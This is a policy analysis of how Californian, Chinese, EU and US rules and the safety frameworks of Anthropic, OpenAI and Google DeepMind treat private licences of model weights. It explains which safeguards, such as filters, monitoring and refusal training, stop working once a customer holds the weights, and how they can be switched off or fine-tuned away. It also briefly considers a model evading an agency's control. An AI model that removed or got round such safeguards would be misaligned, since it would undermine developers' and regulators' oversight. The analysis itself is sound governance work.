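Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on their websites before the system "is made publicly available to Californians for use", whether paid or free. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists the twelve required items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The act sets no penalty of its own.

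A "developer" is someone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system "for use by members of the public". A system that only staff in the bank's San Francisco office can open isn't publicly available in any ordinary sense, even if those staff are Californians.

The drafting history supports this reading. CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) shows that an earlier version defined a developer in terms of use "by a third party for free or for a fee". The bank would have been a third party, but the Legislature replaced that term with "members of the public" before passing the bill. A year later California used "third party" in SB 53, its frontier AI law, so the different wording in AB 2013 looks deliberate.

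The act's exceptions fit less well with the view that supplying a single customer never counts as public. The act exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and made available only to a federal entity, which would hardly need an exemption on that view. It also excludes corporate affiliates and a hospital's medical staff from "members of the public", though few people would have included them anyway. Both provisions are probably left over from earlier wording that referred to third parties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) describes the federal exemption in a June version that still used that term, and the affiliate and hospital exclusion originally qualified it.

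The act doesn't specify how many customers count as the public. Business customers can be included, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) expresses concern about Californians who buy AI products for their businesses without knowing what data went into them. A developer that licenses weights on standard terms to any company that applies has arguably made the model publicly available, even if it never publishes the weights, while a developer with one negotiated contract has not. A developer with thirty bank customers would be wise to post the summary. The Frankfurt developer gains little by staying outside the act, because the EU requires it to publish a training summary even for one customer.

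The position changes if the bank fine-tunes the model and offers an assistant to customers in California. Fine-tuning that materially changes a system's functionality or performance is a substantial modification, which makes the bank a developer. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warns that this definition could cover a wide range of businesses that build leading models into their products. Even without fine-tuning, a bank that builds an assistant has probably designed or produced a system, which would also make it a developer.

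The bank's documentation would be short, however, because it would describe the bank's own documents and not the material the original developer used. The duty covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, which includes data for testing, validation and fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether the original developer must then describe that material, because the act doesn't specify who has to make the system publicly available. If the licence allowed customer-facing products, California could argue that the developer produced the model for public use and that the bank's launch triggered the developer's duty. The argument is much weaker if the licence allowed only internal use. Because the documentation is due before the launch, a developer that permits public products should require advance notice of them.

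### Labels on images, video and audio

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which began to apply in August 2026, originally covered providers whose generative AI system was "publicly accessible" in the state and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that an amending act, SB 1000, removed the user threshold with immediate effect on 30 September. In the text on CalMatters (2026), a "covered provider" is now anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a publicly accessible system.

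Where technically feasible, a covered provider must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that its system creates or alters, but not in text. The disclosure identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation or alteration, and it must be extremely hard to remove. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure.

Deleting the threshold doesn't bring the Frankfurt licence under the act, because a system that only one bank can use still isn't publicly accessible. The change matters more for the bank, because an image generator it offered to 50,000 Californian customers would have been exempt before and now isn't. A text-only assistant produces nothing that must be labelled, though the act, read literally, still requires its provider to offer a detection tool.

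The act also has a clause on licensing to third parties, which applies only if the licensor is a covered provider. The Frankfurt developer has no public system, so the clause doesn't bind it. A developer that runs a public image generator and licenses the same system to a bank would have to follow these steps:

1. When it grants the licence, it notifies the bank of the bank's obligations under the act.
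2. If it learns that the bank has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the bank's authorisation or to notify the bank of the breach.
3. A bank that receives such a notice must restore compliance or stop using the system, including any copies, and report which it did within 96 hours.
4. If the bank doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the developer reports it to the attorney general.

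The clause applies even if the bank offers nothing to the public. A bank that removed the labelling from a model it used only internally would seem to be in breach, if its licensor was a covered provider. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and for a covered provider each day counts as a separate violation.

A bare weights file probably counts as a licensed "system", because the act defines a generative AI system broadly and elsewhere refers to the "model weights" of one. A developer would have a better argument that the licensing clause doesn't apply if it licensed a separate model that it had never offered to the public. The clause refers to a covered provider licensing "its GenAI system", which could mean only the publicly accessible one.

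Before the amendment, providers had to require by contract that licensees keep the labelling capability, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) adds that a provider had to revoke the licence if it knew the licensee had removed that capability. The new version gives the developer a choice, but ending an authorisation doesn't delete a file from the bank's servers, so much depends on the bank's own duty to stop using its copies.

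The act doesn't require the developer to monitor or investigate the bank. But the EU Code of Practice encourages its signatories to collect information from licensees, and a fine-tuning report collected this way could give the developer the knowledge that starts California's 72-hour period.

If the bank builds a public product, it is the party most likely to be the covered provider. As with AB 2013, one could argue from the wording that the original developer also becomes a covered provider, because it produced a system that is now publicly accessible.

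### China's rule for services to the public

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services offered "to the public" in mainland China and excludes companies, research institutions and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology without serving the mainland public. This exclusion, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is much more explicit than anything in the Californian acts.

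If the Frankfurt bank had a branch in Shanghai whose staff used the model for internal work, the measures wouldn't apply, because the bank would be using the technology without serving the public. The exclusion doesn't expressly mention a company that supplies a model to another company, but the supplier hardly needs the exclusion, because delivering a file to one bank isn't a service to the public.

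Hosted access is less clear. Article 22 counts companies that provide services "through programmable interfaces and other means" as providers. If a company runs a public chatbot on a developer's interface, both could therefore be providers. "Other means" might also cover licensed weights behind a public chatbot, but a developer that has only delivered a file isn't providing a continuing service, and most of the duties are written for one.

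If the Shanghai branch opened a chatbot to the public, the bank would clearly be a provider. It would have to sign service agreements with registered users, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models "that have lawful sources", so the bank would also have to check that its licensed model met this requirement. It would have to explain the model's training data and algorithms to the authorities if they asked, which would be difficult unless the licence obliged the developer to help.

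Article 17 also requires security assessments and algorithm filings, but only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Though the measures don't define that phrase, a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages may fall outside it.

### Why legislators choose one trigger or the other

Legislators tend to limit a law to models offered to the public when they want to help people who can't negotiate. AB 2013's author wanted consumers to be able to compare competing AI systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A bank buying a model can demand the information it needs to compare them before it signs, but someone choosing a chatbot depends on what the developer publishes. Opponents feared that disclosure would reveal business strategies, so there is a case for requiring it only where the public benefits.

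Catastrophic risk doesn't depend on the number of customers in the same way. A single recipient can misuse a dangerous model or lose it to thieves. The California Governor's Office announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described guardrails on the development of frontier models and emphasised public safety. Had the law applied only to models offered to the public, it would not have covered a developer's private transfer of its most capable model.

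However, applying AB 2013 only to publicly offered models does not fully serve the law's purpose. The California Labor Federation supported it partly because employers use AI to make decisions about hiring and performance. An employer can do that with a privately licensed system, and its workers would then get no documentation. Copyright holders would get none either, though an illustrator whose drawings were used to train a model has the same grievance whether the developer sold it to one bank or to millions of people.

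The gap in the AI Transparency Act is more serious, because the act's coverage depends on who can use the system, not on who sees its output. A company could use a private image model to make pictures for a public website, and the act would not require a hidden label on them. SB 1050, another California law, closes part of this gap from January 2027. According to National Law Review, it requires whoever creates an advertisement and has it published to include a visible disclosure if the advertisement prominently features a synthetic performer.

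Other new laws also put the duty on the business that deals with the customer, so they don't raise the question of whether it extends to the model's developer. From January 2027, California's AB 1609 will bar companies with more than $500 million in revenue from passing off a customer-service chatbot as human, and require them to offer a human agent on request. A large bank serving Californians would have to comply whichever model it used. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), which takes effect at the same time, covers services "accessible to the general public". The operators it regulates include companies that both develop such a service and make it publicly available.

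Publicity can also lighten a developer's duties, as it does under the EU's open-source exemption and under export rules that spare published weights.

The choice of trigger may also matter in court. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*). An appeal panel appeared sceptical of the company's case in November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The panel had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

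Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California defends AB 2013 as a way to give people accurate information when they decide what to buy. The article warns that a broad ruling for the company challenging the law could also endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws. California's defence suits a law that applies only when a model is offered to the public. It would do little to justify a mandatory public report on a model that only one bank can buy, so California would have to defend such a report on public safety grounds.

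## How do developers' own safety frameworks classify private licences?

Google DeepMind's safety framework has a category that fits a private licence, and the company calls that category "low-risk". Anthropic and OpenAI refer to models as "publicly deployed" or "deployed externally" without defining either term, so their documents don't make clear how to classify a copy of the weights licensed to a bank.

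A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from around the world promised to publish one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, named twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes a commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. That commitment won't stop a company from signing a private licence if the company doesn't regard the licence as deployment.

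### What the frameworks call it

The three frameworks that matter most for private copies of the strongest closed models are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table also includes Mistral because banks run its models on their own servers.

| Developer | Term for supplying outsiders | Definition | Private copies | Cloud partners | On-premises customers |
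|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | "Publicly deployed" | None in the main text | Silent | Not named, but an officer reviews "deployment partnerships" | Silent |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Deployed externally" | None | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "External deployments" | Model releases to entities outside Google | Covers private releases to particular organisations, silent on whether they receive weights | Silent | Silent |
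| Mistral | No published framework on METR's list in December 2025 | – | – | – | – |

Google DeepMind divides external deployments into general releases to the public and "low-risk external deployments", which it defines as small private releases restricted to particular groups or organisations. A licence to a single bank fits that definition. But the definition depends on who receives the model, not on what they receive, so a bank that tries a model through an interface for a week is in the same category as a bank that receives the weights. It is also unclear whether a release is still "small scale" if the one organisation offers the model to a million customers.

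Google DeepMind normally carries out a "critical capability assessment" before it first supplies a new frontier model to outsiders. The assessment tests how close the model is to levels of ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A footnote allows Google DeepMind to skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" one of those levels.

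This is less generous than it looks, since the reviewers have to assume the worst about the model's abilities. The footnote's example is "a small number of trusted testers", who would presumably work through an interface that Google can shut off. Reviewers would find it much harder to accept the worst case if the customer kept the weights. Google DeepMind makes the decision entirely internally and doesn't identify the body responsible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

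Anthropic's policy leaves a gap between publicly and internally deployed models. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, as well as internally deployed models if they pose risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research that go significantly beyond those in earlier reports. A model licensed to one bank and nobody else would be neither public nor purely internal. If its unusual ability were in biological weapons, the rule on internal models wouldn't bring it into the report either, because that rule concerns only misalignment and automated research. Anthropic could include the model voluntarily.

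The gap closes if Anthropic also sells the model to the public, because the report must then cover it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also reviews major contracts for consistency with it. A licence to hand over weights would surely count as a major contract, though the officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

OpenAI has the opposite problem, because its term "deployed externally" is broad but lacks detail. The bank is outside OpenAI, so the term most naturally covers a model running there, and OpenAI described installing a model at Los Alamos as deploying it. OpenAI also keeps its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of that document, reports that a model with "High" biological or chemical abilities always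 triggers security controls, but triggers safeguards against misuse only when OpenAI deploys it externally. If a private copy didn't count as external deployment, OpenAI could supply a model with those abilities without the misuse safeguards.

Mistral, which supplies HSBC and BNP Paribas, has the best-documented private deals of any developer. METR listed it among the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not yet done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and gave it a failing grade. Mistral has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, so it may have an unpublished one.

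### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Most of the safeguards that developers describe work only while the developer runs the model. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) sets out four layers of protection. Anthropic would check who is asking and adjust the safeguards accordingly. Classifiers (separate models) would screen prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Slower, more thorough classifiers would check the answers afterwards. A response team would find new jailbreaks (ways of tricking the model into ignoring its rules) and retrain the classifiers to stop them. All four layers depend on each request passing through Anthropic's systems.

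Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training transfers with the weights. METR's (2025) sample framework for the EU Code also lists training-data filtering, which removes dangerous material, such as detailed weapons protocols, before training so that the model never learns it.

| Safeguard | With hosted access | After the bank has a full copy |
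|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The developer runs them on every request | The developer can supply them, but the bank can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer analyses use for signs of abuse | The developer sees only what the bank reports |
| Account bans and user checks | The developer can identify and remove users | The bank decides who uses the model |
| Patches | One update reaches every user | The bank has to install each update |
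| Withdrawal | The developer can turn the model off | The developer can demand deletion but can't carry it out |
| Refusal training | Works, with filters as a backup | Still works, until somebody fine-tunes it away |
| Filtered training data | Works | Still works, unless somebody supplies the missing material |

Refusal training is a weak safeguard on its own. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights, or letting someone modify them without authorisation, may allow the removal of any safeguard trained into the model or supplied with it. Filtering the training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because teaching the model to comply is not enough. Someone also has to find the missing material and either train the model on it or give it to the model as documents to read while it works. However, a pharmaceutical company may want the same biology that the developer filtered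 out.

Products that seal the weights inside the customer's building are somewhere in between. On Google's isolated machines, for instance, filters could keep running where the customer can't reach them. But a machine with no outside connection can't send logs to its vendor, so the vendor can't monitor use even if the filters keep running.

A private copy is external in law but resembles internal use in practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines external deployment as making systems available "to customers or the public", which covers a bank with a private copy. The paper says external users usually get metered and logged access through a defined interface, with content filters and limited permissions. When a company uses its own models, by contrast, staff can change the model's instructions, connect it to other systems and work with fewer safeguards,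 and regulators aren't informed. The bank's use of its copy would match almost every item in that description of internal use, except that the developer can't see it either.

### What the frameworks require without hosting

None of the three frameworks prescribes a substitute for the safeguards that a private licence removes. Each leaves the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they differ in what the developer must consider.

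Google DeepMind's requirements depend on the model's capabilities. If a model is below all the capability levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable, and its framework adds no requirements for a private copy. If the model has reached a level for misuse, an internal body must approve the remaining risk before any external deployment. That body may consider how likely somebody is to get around or deactivate the safeguards, and how bad the consequences would be. A bank that holds the full weights file is likely to deactivate at least the filters, since it may have a good reason to do so. For the higher set of levels, Google DeepMind also requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

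The same review allows Google DeepMind to count small scale in favour of approval. The company may also consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case one more copy adds little risk. Both factors are reasonable, but they make it easy for a reviewer who wants to approve a private licence to justify doing so.

OpenAI's framework requires safety measures that take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", a phrase that also appears in the EU Code. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further measures. OpenAI also records why it accepts the risk and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold. If those reasons relied on OpenAI's own monitoring, handing over the weights ought to be such a condition, as under the EU Code.

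Harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, is the harder case for OpenAI. OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may address this risk better than testing beforehand, and its risk tier for manipulation is still exploratory. Licensing a private copy removes that monitoring, and the framework doesn't require testing in its place. This would matter a great deal for a licensee in political advertising, but hardly at all for a bank's internal assistant.

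OpenAI's list of ways to learn about incidents has a similar weakness. It includes automated monitoring, user feedback, and notices from regulators or the press, but with a private copy, only the slower ones remain unless the contract adds a duty to report. OpenAI's examples of when to update its report to the EU also concern its own activities, such as a model's integration "into OpenAI's systems". They don't mention integrations like the bank's, which would happen in the bank's systems, though the examples aren't exhaustive.

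Anthropic plans to keep its classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones and to use access controls for trusted users who are exempt from them. So Anthropic could describe a bank with a private copy of the weights as a trusted user. Under a similar arrangement in its October 2024 plan, Anthropic would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use, and the vetting would compensate for weaker safeguards. But that plan concerns safeguards on a service Anthropic runs, and Anthropic described it as non-binding. Anthropic also undertakes to track and report noteworthy deviations from the protections described in a Risk Report, but generally in a later report, which could come months after the bank receives the weights.

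Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, the original policy included a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own. The earlier policy would have been stricter about private licences than the current one, provided that a licence counted as deployment.

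### Lighter or stricter treatment

Developers have a fair case for treating private licences lightly. They can refuse any customer they don't trust. A supervised bank has a reputation, a compliance department and assets a court can reach, unlike a criminal who opens a chatbot account with a stolen credit card. Kwon and Casper note that companies accept weaker safeguards for internal use because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, and the bank's users would also be its employees. Google DeepMind writes that small private deployments may pose "substantially less risk" than large or public ones.

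This argument concerns misuse by the customer and is much weaker on theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two separate standards, one to make a model harder to misuse and one to protect its weights from theft. Neither standard was written for a private licence. The bank obtained the weights lawfully, so no theft has occurred, and the safeguards against misuse no longer run on the developer's machines.

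Each customer that holds a copy of the weights is also another place they can be stolen from. If every site had a 1% chance each year of losing its copy, independently of the others, one site would have about a 5% chance of a theft over five years, and ten sites would have about a 40% chance of at least one. After a single theft, the thieves can publish the weights. The 1% is only illustrative, and real sites differ a lot, so a developer with many private customers should worry mostly about the weakest of them.

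Security research gives some idea of what protection a customer would need. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it should withstand, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic refer to its levels. For models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, which may include an insider-risk team, background checks and a round-the-clock response team. For models that have substantially sped up AI research, it recommends level 3, which adds measures to stop anyone from reaching the weights alone. Level 4, which it recommends for models that could fully replace a research team, adds isolation of the weights and stronger data centres. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry use roughly level 4 for models that could stand in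 for scarce experts on new biological weapons.

A large bank could probably meet much of the lowest standard, but the higher ones conflict with its reason for wanting a copy of the weights. Anthropic's plans included giving its researchers tools that don't touch the weights directly, requiring two people to approve access, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. A bank that wants to fine-tune the model on its own machines needs the direct access that Anthropic was trying to take away from its staff.

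Google DeepMind stops at security level 2 plus for weapons models because the groups such a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That assumption is sensible for Google's data centres. It fails if Google licenses the same weights to a small company with ordinary office security, because groups that couldn't steal them from Google might be able to steal them from the licensee.

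The remaining difficulty is recalling the weights. Even if the contract lets the developer demand deletion and audit the known machines, nobody can prove that no backup survives. The customer may also depend on the model for its daily work and disagree with the developer about the risk.

A private licence seems to deserve lighter treatment than public release, where the developer immediately loses control over misuse, theft and recall, but stricter treatment than hosted access, at least when the customer can read the weights. Google DeepMind labels private licensing "low-risk" only in comparison with public release.

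The risk also depends on whether anyone can already download an equally capable model. If they can, a copy stolen from a bank changes little. The Frankfurt developer's licence would be most worrying in its first months, when the model may still be more capable than any open one. Customers would also pay the most for it then.

### How a framework becomes enforceable

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted from AGORA's copy of the act). California's legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, and it made the practice compulsory without setting the content in detail. A developer therefore writes many of its own rules, and the attorney general can seek a penalty when it breaks one. New York's matching duty begins in January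 2027.

"Deploy" can therefore mean one thing in the statute and another in a developer's framework. The statutory definition, which covers supply to a single third party, determines when a transparency report is due, and no developer can change that by defining the word differently. The framework's wording determines which tests and safeguards the developer has bound itself to. If a framework requires filters on "publicly deployed" models, the developer could deliver an unfiltered copy to the Frankfurt bank without breaking that rule, though it would still have to publish a transparency report. The same delivery would violate a framework that requires filters on every external deployment.

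If a framework does not define its terms, as OpenAI's does not, a court would have to decide what they mean. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Californian law and takes its definition of a frontier model from that law. A court could naturally read "deployed externally" in light of that law too, so that one customer is enough. OpenAI would then have to assess and justify the risk of a private copy as it would for any other deployment. Proving a breach would still be difficult, because OpenAI applies most of these measures "as appropriate".

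The security section of OpenAI's framework lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people among its protections for "unreleased model weights". The better reading of the state laws is that a customer's confidential copy is still unreleased. If so, OpenAI has told the public that it protects such copies in these ways, and it would need the customer to use the same protections or be able to show that other measures were appropriate.

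In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and said that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. The gap between "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" is therefore in a voluntary document. California can enforce the Compliance Framework, which covers risk assessment, safeguards, weight protection and incident response. The voluntary policy still carries legal risk, because SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A Risk Report that described Anthropic's filters as protecting a model, while a customer ran the same model without them, might come close to violating that rule.

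Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to honour contracts with third parties, but SB 53 doesn't allow developers to redact a transparency report for that reason.

Google DeepMind doesn't state whether its framework is the one it relies on in California. If it is, and a private licence qualified for the framework's exemption for low-risk external deployments, Google could skip the main risk assessment and publish its transparency report on time with very little in the summary of risk assessments. SB 53 doesn't require the same tests for every customer.

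A developer may also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could adopt an exception for private licences, deliver the weights the next day, and publish the exception almost a month later. The transparency report would already be public by then, so careful readers might notice the mismatch.

The Frankfurt developer must have a framework only if it counts as a large frontier developer. If it does, it would be wise to write a rule for private copies before it signs any agreement. The rule could distinguish sealed copies from readable ones, set a minimum security level for customers, and specify which hosted safeguards a customer must run for itself. The rule would also bind the developer, so a promise to audit every licensee would become a legal duty.

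## What changes when the customer is a government or is abroad?

A developer that supplies a government still has most of its duties under the AI laws, though it can often keep more of the deal secret. A licence signed outside the EU can still make the developer a provider under EU law, and US export rules can restrict sending a customer abroad a private copy of weights that the developer would have been free to publish.

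### A defence ministry in the EU

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body they entrust with the work. It also does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

Suppose the developer delivers its weights only to the German defence ministry instead of the bank. If the ministry builds a tool for planning operations, that tool is an AI system, and the Act's military exclusion covers it. The weights alone are a model, and the exclusion doesn't mention models. The omission looks deliberate, because the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) name both systems and models. Read literally, the Act gives the developer all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, including publishing a summary of the training content,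 even though only the ministry can use the model.

There are good arguments against such a literal reading. Recital 24 bases the exclusion on member states' responsibility for national security and the special character of defence policy, and both reasons apply to models as much as systems. The sentence on national security powers isn't limited to systems either, so Germany could object if the AI Office asked for documentation on a secret model. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a member state may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. But these protections belong to the state, so a developer that ignored the Act because its customer was a ministry would be relying on Germany to invoke them.

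Supplying a finished system instead of the weights alone would fit the wording of the exclusion more closely. It might not be enough, because under recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, the rules for models apply even when a model is part of a system. It would be safer for the ministry to agree a position with the AI Office before delivery.

All this matters only if the model has no civilian customers. If the provider also licenses it to a bank in the EU, the usual duties apply, however the ministry uses its copy.

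The ministry's systems also fall under the Act if it puts them to civilian use. Under recital 24, a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes is covered, and a body that uses a military system for civilian purposes, even temporarily, must make it comply. A ministry that used its planning tool to rank applicants for civilian jobs would therefore have a high-risk system. Law enforcement use also remains covered under the recital, so a police force can't use the exclusion for ordinary police work.

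The EU AI Act treats a finance ministry like any other customer. The ministry could also become a provider if it commissioned a model and offered it to companies, since the Act's definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body".

### Government agencies under the state laws

Supplying a government agency is deployment only if the agency is a "third party", a term that neither California nor New York defines. New York defines "person" with a list that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A developer might argue that an agency isn't a person and so can't be a third party, which would mean that supplying it isn't deployment.

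The argument is weak because the definition of deploying doesn't use the word "person". In ordinary speech, an agency that buys a model from a company is a third party to that company. The definition of a person does affect who counts as a frontier developer. A government laboratory that trained its own model with more than 10^26 operations would have no duties under New York's act, but a company that licensed such a model to the laboratory would.

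The federal FRONTIER Act's exception for confidential deployments also supports treating supply to an agency as deployment, because the exception would be much less necessary otherwise.

A federal customer changes what the developer has to assess. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. The definitions exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." If a federal weapons laboratory lawfully uses the model in warhead research, the developer can leave the dangers of that research out of its summaries.

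The exclusion for lawful federal activity can't cover everything that might go wrong at the laboratory. Someone who steals the weights isn't carrying out federal activity, and an employee who uses them to plan an attack isn't acting lawfully. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when an agency runs the model lawfully and the model evades the agency's control, because the wording doesn't specify whether to attribute that risk to the agency's activity or to the model.

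The exclusion doesn't extend to state, city or foreign governments. A developer that licensed its weights to the German defence ministry would have to assess the same risks as if it had licensed them to a bank.

The New York State Senate's text allows national security redactions only to protect the security "of the United States". A developer that wanted to hide details of its work for a German ministry would therefore need another ground, such as protecting its own trade secrets. A developer working for an American agency must still publish a report, but it has to explain its redactions only as far as secrecy allows, so the report on a classified project could be almost empty.

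California's act doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a federal contract might therefore override the act's requirement to publish a report, which a confidentiality clause in a bank's licence can't do. New York's act has no such exception.

New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, and it exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. These exemptions cover the institutions themselves, so a company that licenses weights to one of them for general use would still seem to be deploying the model.

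### A licence signed outside the EU

Suppose the developer's only customer is an American bank in New York, and nobody in the EU has access to the model. The developer hasn't placed the model on the Union market. A few months later, the bank opens an assistant built on the model to customers in Frankfurt.

In paragraph 58 of its guidelines, the European Commission considers the model in this case to be on the Union market once the bank places its system there or puts it into service there. Its stated aim is for all general-purpose models used in the Union to comply with the Act. Under paragraph 59, the developer is then the provider of the model, unless the developer has ruled out use in the Union.

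The developer can thus become a provider on a date that its customer chooses. By then it should have appointed an EU representative, notified the Commission and assessed the model's systemic risks, all of which takes time. The licence should therefore either forbid the bank from opening the tool in the EU or require several months' notice. Staff use matters too, because the bank would also be putting a system into service in the Union if it gave one to its own employees in Frankfurt.

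If the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the bank becomes the model's provider when it opens the tool. The exclusion must cover distributing and using the model on the EU market, including integrating it into systems meant for that market. The Commission gives no sample clause. A licence that grants rights "for use in the United States" implies an exclusion, but a developer would be better protected if the contract named the EU and mentioned integrated products.

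The bank becomes the provider without having fine-tuned anything, so the one-third compute test doesn't protect it. A modifier has to document only its own changes, but this bank would presumably have to document the entire model, including training data it has never seen. It would also have the systemic-risk duties, which it could hardly meet without the developer's help, and a developer that has excluded the EU has little reason to help. A bank with plans for Europe should refuse the clause or ask for the documentation as part of the deal.

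The American bank could challenge the Commission's approach in court because Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the bank did neither. The text better supports the Commission's treatment of the developer, since a developer that has forbidden distribution and use on the Union market can say that it never supplied the model there. If a court accepted both arguments, the model would be in use in Frankfurt without any provider, which is the gap the Commission wanted to close.

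A licence clause excluding the EU also works only if the developer keeps the model out of the EU generally. If the developer already sells hosted access in Paris, it is the model's provider, and a clause in the New York licence doesn't change that.

The bank might instead keep the assistant in New York and send only its results, such as credit scores, to Frankfurt. The Act's rules for systems can still apply, because Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use a system's output in the Union. But that provision mentions only systems, and paragraph 58 applies only if the bank places the system on the Union market or puts it into service there. The developer's duties for the model therefore probably don't begin.

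### Sending weights out of the United States

If the developer is American, delivering the weights to Frankfurt is also an export. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner". The definition also covers a "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A German employee in the bank's New York office who can open the weights file might receive a deemed export.

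Whether weights are "technology" in this sense isn't settled, but *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, concludes that access to them probably is a release of technology. The bank could argue that the weights are like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the definition of a deemed export excludes. That wouldn't help with the copy sent to Frankfurt, because an actual shipment abroad is an export whatever the item is.

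Unclassified technology or software is outside the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the online edition of US federal regulations. A model that anyone may download and pass on fits that description. The Frankfurt licence meets neither condition, because only the bank gets the weights and the contract forbids it to share them.

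An item can be subject to the regulations without needing a government licence. For most items, the need for a licence depends on whether BIS has listed them, where they are going, who will use them and for what. No list entry now covers model weights as such, though one did on paper for almost two years.

### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, under classification number 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting later fine-tuning, and required a licence for every destination. BIS would have refused applications for most destinations by default.

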